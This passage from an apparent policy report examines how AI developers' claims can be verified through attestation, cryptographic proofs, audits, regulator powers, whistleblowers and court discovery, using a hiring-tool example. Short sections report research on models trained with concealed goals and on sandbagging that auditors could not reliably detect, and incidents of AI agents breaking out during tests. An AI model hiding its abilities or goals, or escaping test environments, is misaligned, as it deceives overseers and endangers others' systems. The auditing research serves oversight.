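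A genuine attestation report shows that a file with a certain hash is running. It doesn't show how good the model is, so the vendor still needs tests of that file. It also doesn't show how the developer trained the model, unless the training took place on attested hardware.

### Proofs of training

A proof of training is supposed to show that a developer produced a model from the data it declared. In the simplest kind, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the training settings and hashes of the data in the order the model was trained on it. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result is close enough to the copy the developer saved.

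Suppose the run has 10,000 intervals and the developer faked 5% of them. A verifier who repeats 60 intervals at random has about a 95% chance of hitting at least one fake, using 0.6% of the original computation. Smaller lies are much harder to catch. If the developer hid undeclared data in a single interval, the same verifier would have a 0.6% chance of choosing it. This is a problem in the running example because the annotation firm's preferences about career gaps might enter during a short phase at the end, so the verifier should always repeat that phase.

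*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tested checks of this kind on language models with at most about a billion parameters. Repeating the same training on different hardware gives slightly different numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that dishonest developers can exploit this tolerance. The verifier must also see the data and the saved models, which a developer is unlikely to show to a customer.

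### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about its model without revealing the model:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. It translates the model's calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct.
3. It produces a proof that the committed weights turn a given input into a given output.
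4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation.

In a discrimination case, the developer could prove that the committed model gave the applicant's CV a score of 58. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) used *zkLLM* to produce such proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes each. At 15 minutes per proof, proving one calculation for each of 10,000 applications, one after another, would take about 104 days. Proving a long summary would take longer than proving a score, because generating the summary takes many calculations. Proving only the disputed scores, or a random sample, would take far less time.

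Zero-knowledge proofs of training are much further from practical use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. Checking the finished proof took 130 milliseconds. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps.

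The table gives the published demonstrations described above. Costs have probably fallen since.

| Method | Model size | Cost | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation (2024) | 70 billion parameters | Under 7% slowdown for most requests | Which files are running, if the hardware is sound |
| Repeating parts of the training (2023) | Up to about 1 billion | A small share of the training cost | That the sampled intervals match the declared data |
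| Zero-knowledge proof of an output (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per proof | That the committed model produced this output |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (2024) | 10 million | 15 minutes per training step | That training on the committed data produced the model |

### Lawful data and meaningful tests

None of these methods can establish that the developer was allowed to use its data. A perfect proof of training could show that a model learned only from a dataset with a particular hash, but that dataset could still consist of pirated books. A developer that has committed to its dataset could in principle prove that a certain file isn't in it. That would give a novelist something like the yes-or-no lookup discussed earlier, but changing one comma in her novel produces a different hash, so an almost identical copy would go undetected. The developer would also have to search for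 near-copies and prove that the search was thorough. Even then, whether it needed a licence, and whether it had one, would remain legal questions.

Proofs about evaluations have a similar gap. A developer could prove that its model scored 94% on a fairness test without revealing the model or the questions. But the test might include no applicants with career gaps, or the model might have seen the questions during training. The developer might also have run 50 tests and proved only the best result. It could rule out this selective reporting by committing to a single test before seeing any results, but someone who knows about hiring would still have to read the questions.

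## Access for auditors and regulators

An external auditor or regulator could read those questions, and much else, if the firm gave them access. What they can establish depends on the access the firm grants or the law requires, and on whether they are free to report the results.

### What each level of access can establish

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough. White-box access also lets examiners inspect the model's weights and internal calculations, and train it further. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. The table applies these levels to the recruitment tool and adds interviews with staff.

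| Access | What the examiner could establish | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether scores fall when an otherwise identical application has a career gap | Where the penalty came from; behaviour that the test applications don't trigger |
| Weights and internal calculations | Whether the model represents career gaps internally, and whether suppressing that changes the score | Whether anyone knew about the penalty |
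| Documents, data and staff | That the annotators' instructions favoured summaries mentioning gaps; when the developer noticed, and what it decided | Whether the model behaves as the documents describe |

Queries can miss rare failures. Suppose the tool badly misjudges one application in 5,000. An examiner who tries 1,000 random applications has an 82% chance of seeing no such failure. With access to the model's weights, the examiner can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and search for one directly.

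Some experimental evidence supports wider access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. Four teams is a very small sample, and the experiment doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data.

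Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee that auditors can tell whether it is hiding abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones did, even with access to the internals. Further training on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had no hidden abilities.

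Developers object that wider access could lead to leaks of valuable model weights. Casper and colleagues reply that examiners don't need their own copy, because they could run their tools on the developer's machines through a special interface or work on site under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements would address most of the risk, though the developer would still have to build the interface or supervise the visit.

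Some important evidence isn't technical. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. A recruitment vendor that stops testing for bias after checking sex and ethnicity makes such a choice. An examiner would find evidence of that choice in meeting notes or by asking the person who made it.

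### Who pays, and who approves the report

Firms often choose and pay their own auditors, and the best evidence on the effects of this arrangement comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Emissions are also easier to check by repeat measurement than the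 fairness of a hiring tool, because people may disagree about what counts as fair.

An evaluator can refuse payment and still depend on the developer for access. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but its August 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. A developer needs a way to keep its secrets out of print, but a right to approve the whole report goes further and leaves readers unable to know what the evaluator would otherwise have written. A better contract would let the developer remove only specified kinds of secrets and require the evaluator to mark each removal, much as SB 53 does for developers' own publications.

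Audits vary widely in how much work they involve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would help an employer judge how far to trust a vendor's certificate.

The vendor of the recruitment tool may carry out the Act's conformity assessment itself, so EU law doesn't require an outside auditor. The code of practice calls for independent external evaluators for the most advanced general-purpose models, but with exceptions, including one for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

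### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required outside audits of hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

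*impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group*

If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is often treated as a warning sign in US discrimination cases. The audit doesn't measure career gaps, so a penalty for them would show up only if gaps were more common in one of the groups compared.

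For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). These figures don't show that more than 95% of employers were breaking the law.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool qualifies only if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Employers decide whether their tool qualifies and don't have to disclose their decision. An employer whose reviewer spends 12 seconds on each summary could argue that the score is one factor among several and publish nothing.

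A missing report can therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". If 5% of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean 92% compliance, but if half of them did, compliance would be only 9%. Neither the researchers nor a regulator who only reads websites can tell what the actual rate is.

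The same discretion may make the published results look too favorable. Nearly all the ratios in the reports were above 0.8, but an employer with a worse result has a good reason to drop the tool, or reclassify it as exempt, before publishing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, who said that data was hard to get and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

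In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools. The responsible city department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline didn't reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had therefore missed potential violations that were visible from outside, though the audit doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law, because one company can have several potential violations.

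Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because applicants who never received the notice usually don't know there was a tool to complain about. A simple improvement would be to require every large employer to state whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it claims an exemption, why. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and the city could check the other employers' reasons for claiming exemptions.

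### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission doesn't have to rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues with them its "first tool of choice", but says it may use formal powers where the dialogues aren't sufficient.

The usual formal step is an information request. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation a developer must keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A reply is better evidence than a voluntary report because the developer can be fined for answering falsely.

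If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without first finding the answers insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence designed to escalate, which is accurate for ordinary compliance but too strict for systemic risk.

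The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists queries, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use as forms of access, which can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the developer from collecting the test questions, but also leaves it without its own record if it wants to dispute the results.

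Outside experts may do the work. When the Commission judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Developers can object to an expert but can't veto one.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then ask a developer to comply with its documentation duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so concerns from documentation alone are not enough. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on preliminary evidence of an infringement.

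The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million, and one with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct.

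These powers cover the developer in the running example, but not the recruitment vendor, which a national authority will generally supervise. Using the powers also requires staff, and according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of the Office's staff work on AI safety.

### The first test, after the 2026 breaches

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to grant it access voluntarily. In May, OpenAI intended to give it access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to do the same for its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access* (2026). Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

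That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had breached Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic disclosed the first three of the Claude break-ins described earlier.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. The Office had 40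 safety staff to read the replies, barely more than one per company.

By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged them insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes that detail to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and Constantin's outlet had not verified it. Nobody has published the documents, so outsiders can't judge what was missing.

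In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' earlier disclosures had apparently not established even the number of incidents, since the Commission still had to ask for it.

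The companies may have a legal defence. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the breaches because they happened during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't seem to fit that definition.

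The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would be strongest for a model already on sale when the tests took place. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be able to inspect a model thoroughly after its release but have little authority over the period when these breaches happened.

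In early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no infringement finding or fine.

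Even a successful case would leave the wider problem that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. An open letter that Uuk summarises points this out and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena. On-site inspectors could see decisions as people made them, but they might also come to share the company's view of what is normal.

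### Filing with the state in China

Chinese law requires firms to disclose more about their algorithms to the regulator than to the public. Since March 2022, firms whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Firms submit the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment report, but the public registry contains a much shorter description. In August 2023, China added rules for generative AI services offered to the public, which must pass a security assessment if they have the same potential influence. By the end of 2024, 302 such services had completed the process.

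The technical standard behind the assessment requires developers to sample their training data and test the model's answers for several kinds of risk, including discrimination. It also requires them to test for political content that the state prohibits, so a thorough state review is not proof that users are protected. A rejected applicant can't read the discrimination results or find out whether the CAC acted on them. The rules may not cover an internal hiring tool, because they are aimed at services for the public.

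Filing lets a developer give a regulator trade secrets or security details that it couldn't safely publish. It also gives the state an overview of the market, which New York lacked, without having to search websites. But the firm becomes accountable only to the state. The public benefits if someone else, such as a court, a parliament or an independent auditor, can check what the state does with the files.

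China's CAC requires products built on a registered model to display the model's name and filing number, which gives the public information that the EU and New York don't. Under such a rule, Cursor's users would have learned about Kimi K2.5 from the product page, and an employer would know whose model was scoring its applicants.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Examiners who can question staff learn more if the staff feel free to answer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

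The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Settling the dispute would require the messages, the policy in force at the time, and the investigation's findings. Either way, employees who deal with outside evaluators now have a reason to say less, unless their employer writes down clearly what they may share.

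### Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures that an employer would rather prevent. California's SB 53 covers employees of large AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The larger developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions don't protect an employee who reports that a model penalizes job applicants for career gaps, because that isn't a catastrophic risk.

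The EU's protection is broader. The Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026. A person with reasonable grounds to believe the information is true can report directly to an authority, and an employer who dismisses her for it must prove that it had another reason. The directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers. The AI Office has a secure online reporting tool and promises confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The directive protects people who go to the press only under narrower conditions, for example if an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

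METR is a private organisation, so neither law clearly protects an employee who reports a concern to it rather than to an authority. Lawmakers could extend protection to these reports by letting regulators designate evaluators to receive them, provided the evaluators keep trade secrets confidential.

In the running example, an annotator may be the only person willing to reveal the career-gap instruction. On paper, the directive could protect her as a supplier's worker, but if she works for a subcontractor in Nairobi, an EU rule probably would not save her job.

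Her account alone might not prove much, since she could be mistaken or have a grievance, but she can tell the examiner what to look for. The AI Office could then ask the developer for the annotation instructions from a particular month, and the developer would have to produce them or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

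## Disclosure ordered by courts and requested by affected people

Regulators use the records they obtain from developers to enforce the AI Act, and normally don't share them with people an AI system has harmed. To get compensation, those people have to prove their case, mostly with evidence that belongs to the firm they are suing or its suppliers.

### What the applicant has to prove

Suppose the applicant with the three-year career gap sues the employer. Women take such breaks more often than men, so a penalty for gaps could be indirect sex discrimination. In EU law, this means a rule that looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. She must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate, or that the rule is a necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

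This is a lighter burden than most claimants have, but she has only her CV and a rejection letter, and she still needs records that others hold. Only reruns of the model, which the vendor and the developer control, could show whether the gap lowered her score. To show that the penalty affects women more, she needs other applicants' scores. To show whether the score decided the outcome, she needs the employer's log of what the reviewer did.

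The EU's Court of Justice dealt with similar problems long before AI. In 1989 it considered a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss that was so opaque that women couldn't tell why they earned less on average than men. It ruled that once the women had shown the difference across a large enough group, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. In 2012 the court considered the case of Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview or a reason. It ruled that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's complete silence as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

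The applicant could use both rulings, but neither gives her the numbers she is missing. She knows at most her own score, while the women at Danfoss already knew the average wages.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will give people injured by defective products more help, and it treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the date given before a correction in May. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

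The applicant can't use the directive to claim compensation for the rejection itself. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. According to the preamble in the text published by the Council of the EU, discrimination and purely economic loss don't trigger liability by themselves.

For example, a diabetic patient's glucose monitor might recommend the wrong dose of insulin, using software that the manufacturer built on another company's AI model. If the patient sues the manufacturer and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 of the directive requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal. The directive doesn't define "plausible", but hospital records and the monitor's saved readings might be enough.

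Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The patient could probably get the safety tests for his version of the software, but not every email about the product. The court can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than as a million lines of raw logs, even if that means compiling a new document.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the patient can't prove:

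| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, for example because it lacks the logging that the law requires | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
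| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it doesn't automatically lose the case by withholding evidence. Withholding evidence leads only to a presumed defect, and the patient still needs the presumption in the fourth or fifth row, or other evidence, to connect the defect to his injury.

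The fifth row is probably the most important for AI. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works. Suppose a national court normally needs to be about 90% sure, and the patient's expert can make it only 60% sure. The patient would lose under the ordinary rule, but could win under this one if the manufacturer had no good answer. The percentages are illustrative, since the directive doesn't put a number on "likely".

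The supply chain creates a gap here too, because a defendant has to disclose only what it has, and the directive leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. If the manufacturer never received the developer's test results, it can't disclose them. The patient can also sue the developer, because the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer that built it in. A model that runs on a cloud host may count as a component if the monitor can't work without it. As a defendant, the developer would have to disclose its own evidence, but the patient must first identify the developer and make a plausible case that its model was at fault.

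A product that can't keep legally required logs is presumed defective, but the preamble doesn't mention cases where a firm kept the logs for the minimum period and then deleted them.

The patient's rights will also depend on where he lives, because each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. At least four states have therefore passed their laws, and a few more may have done so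 during the autumn.

In a state that misses the deadline, the patient generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. He would have to persuade the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, or seek damages from the state. The new national laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals seem to make the "excessive difficulties" test easier to meet, which may conflict with the directive.

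### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. Cristina Frattone explains in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that it would have helped people who sue under ordinary national liability law, which can cover losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. A court could have ordered disclosure before a person sued, and could have presumed causation once that person had proved the other elements of the claim.

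Disclosure before suing would have been particularly useful in a long supply chain, because the applicant could have found out whether the employer, the vendor or the developer was the right defendant before paying for a lawsuit. The Product Liability Directive gives claimants a right to disclosure only once a case is under way, although national law may provide more.

The proposal could have excluded her anyway, because its preamble suggested that it wouldn't cover damage caused by a human assessment when an AI system had only provided information or a recommendation. The employer would surely have pointed to the reviewer who spent 12 seconds on her summary. Frattone thinks courts could have avoided this exclusion by following the SCHUFA ruling described earlier, under which a score counts as a decision if someone else draws strongly on it.

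The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. A year later, Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for its return. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led work on the amended AI Act, replied that the Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. That reply doesn't address access to evidence. The Act requires firms to create records but gives an injured person very few rights to see them.

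### Asking for an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act contains one of those few rights. A person significantly affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final decision. The applicant probably can't use this right before December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment. She could then ask the employer what part the score played, but the employer couldn't explain details that the vendor hadn't given it.

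The GDPR gives affected people the right to access their personal data, normally free of charge and within a month. If the decision about them was automated, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This second right is easier to enforce against a firm that rejects people without human review, because a firm whose reviewer approved the decision may deny that it was automated.

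The leading case on what the firm must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secret protection for the rest. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, then declared that the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new.

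CK challenged this, and a court-appointed expert said she would need the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check the answer, the company would also have to list scores from the six months before and after hers.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Giving her a complex formula or algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. One acceptable explanation would tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different.

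That suits the applicant, who doesn't need the model's weights to learn that her score would have been 66 instead of 58 without the gap. The vendor could find this out by rerunning the model, if the developer still offered it, and the result would be more reliable than the model's own explanation.

According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the Court of Justice also ruled that a firm claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores on the expert's list. The Court of Justice rejected blanket rules like an Austrian law that had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

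### The case for secrecy

Firms have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. A vendor may have spent years developing its scoring method, and a competitor could support a lawsuit just to see it. Applicants who knew exactly how the tool scored CVs could write theirs to suit it. The evidence also contains information about people outside the dispute, such as other applicants. If firms expect every internal test to end up in court, some will run fewer tests.

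The last problem is hard to solve, but courts have ways to deal with most of the others. Under EU trade secret law, a judge can limit who sees a document or attends a hearing, and publish the judgment with passages removed. At least one person from each side must have access, along with that side's lawyers. The Product Liability Directive requires courts to have similar powers. In the United States, judges often restrict the most sensitive documents to lawyers and outside experts. Authors suing OpenAI had to inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without an internet connection.

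These measures have drawbacks. When only the applicant's lawyer may read the annotation instructions, the applicant can't point out that a passage describes her own case, and the public learns nothing. Still, for a court deciding one claim, restricted access is almost always better than no access. A firm that refuses even restricted access should have to explain which realistic leak it fears.

### Mobley v. Workday

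US courts can compel much more disclosure, because each side must normally hand over relevant evidence before trial, in a process called discovery. A claimant can also demand records from companies that aren't parties to the case. But the complaint usually has to survive a motion to dismiss before discovery begins.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform, and every employer had rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Evidence of this sort, which an outsider could collect, suggested that software had made the decision but didn't show how.

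Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions and that it only supplies tools. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Her ruling kept the vendor in the case as a defendant, which was important for evidence as well as liability. In May 2025, she allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim. Workday had stated in its filings that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period concerned, though that figure doesn't show how many an AI feature had scored.

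Workday next argued that the case should not cover the AI features of HiredScore, a company it had bought in 2024, because they were a separate product. Lin included them in July 2025 and ordered Workday to provide a list of the customers that had turned them on. Applicants can often see from a web address that an employer uses Workday, but not whether it has enabled HiredScore. New York City's hiring law was meant to give candidates similar information, but researchers found few of the notices it requires.

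Without the customer list, people couldn't have known whether they belonged to the group that was suing. The list doesn't show how the features scored anyone. It also doesn't show that the features discriminated, and Lin's 2025 orders didn't decide whether they did.

### The copyright cases

Authors and newspapers have used discovery to find out where developers got their training data. The table compares what discovery revealed with the developers' earlier public descriptions.

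| Company | What it had published | What emerged in court |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 used a new mix of "publicly available sources" | Staff downloaded pirated books from the shadow library LibGen; a memo recorded approval after escalation to "MZ" |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 used public internet data, non-public data from third parties, and data from contractors or generated internally | The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones |

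Meta's description wasn't exactly false, since anyone could download the books from LibGen. But a developer that used only lawful sources could have written the same words, so readers couldn't tell from them whether Meta had used pirated books. The descriptions also cover particular models, while the lawsuits dealt with the companies' conduct more widely. The court documents were informative largely because employees had written them for each other, without knowing that outsiders would read them.

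Meta had been more open about the first Llama model, whose February 2023 paper named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a training source. Writers who sued Meta that July relied on this in their complaint. Meta published the vaguer Llama 2 description 11 days after they sued. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, but other developers could easily have concluded that naming its sources makes a company easier to sue. Mandatory disclosure removes some of the advantage of staying silent, because companies that would otherwise withhold this information have to publish it too.

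The authors lost their main claim even though the messages had been disclosed. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, mainly because they had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. The messages could prove where Meta got the books, but not how the training affected sales.

*The New York Times* and other publishers wanted OpenAI's records of what ChatGPT had told its users. In May 2025 a judge ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to delete. That duty ended in September. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

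OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. Even if that is true, up to 2,000 of them might be relevant. The publishers also had no other way to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so it is understandable that they wanted a large sample. But the users weren't parties to the case, and removing names doesn't always hide who wrote a long personal conversation. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and produce only the relevant chats, which would have protected users better but let OpenAI, the defendant, choose the evidence.

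### Cost, delay, settlements and sealed files

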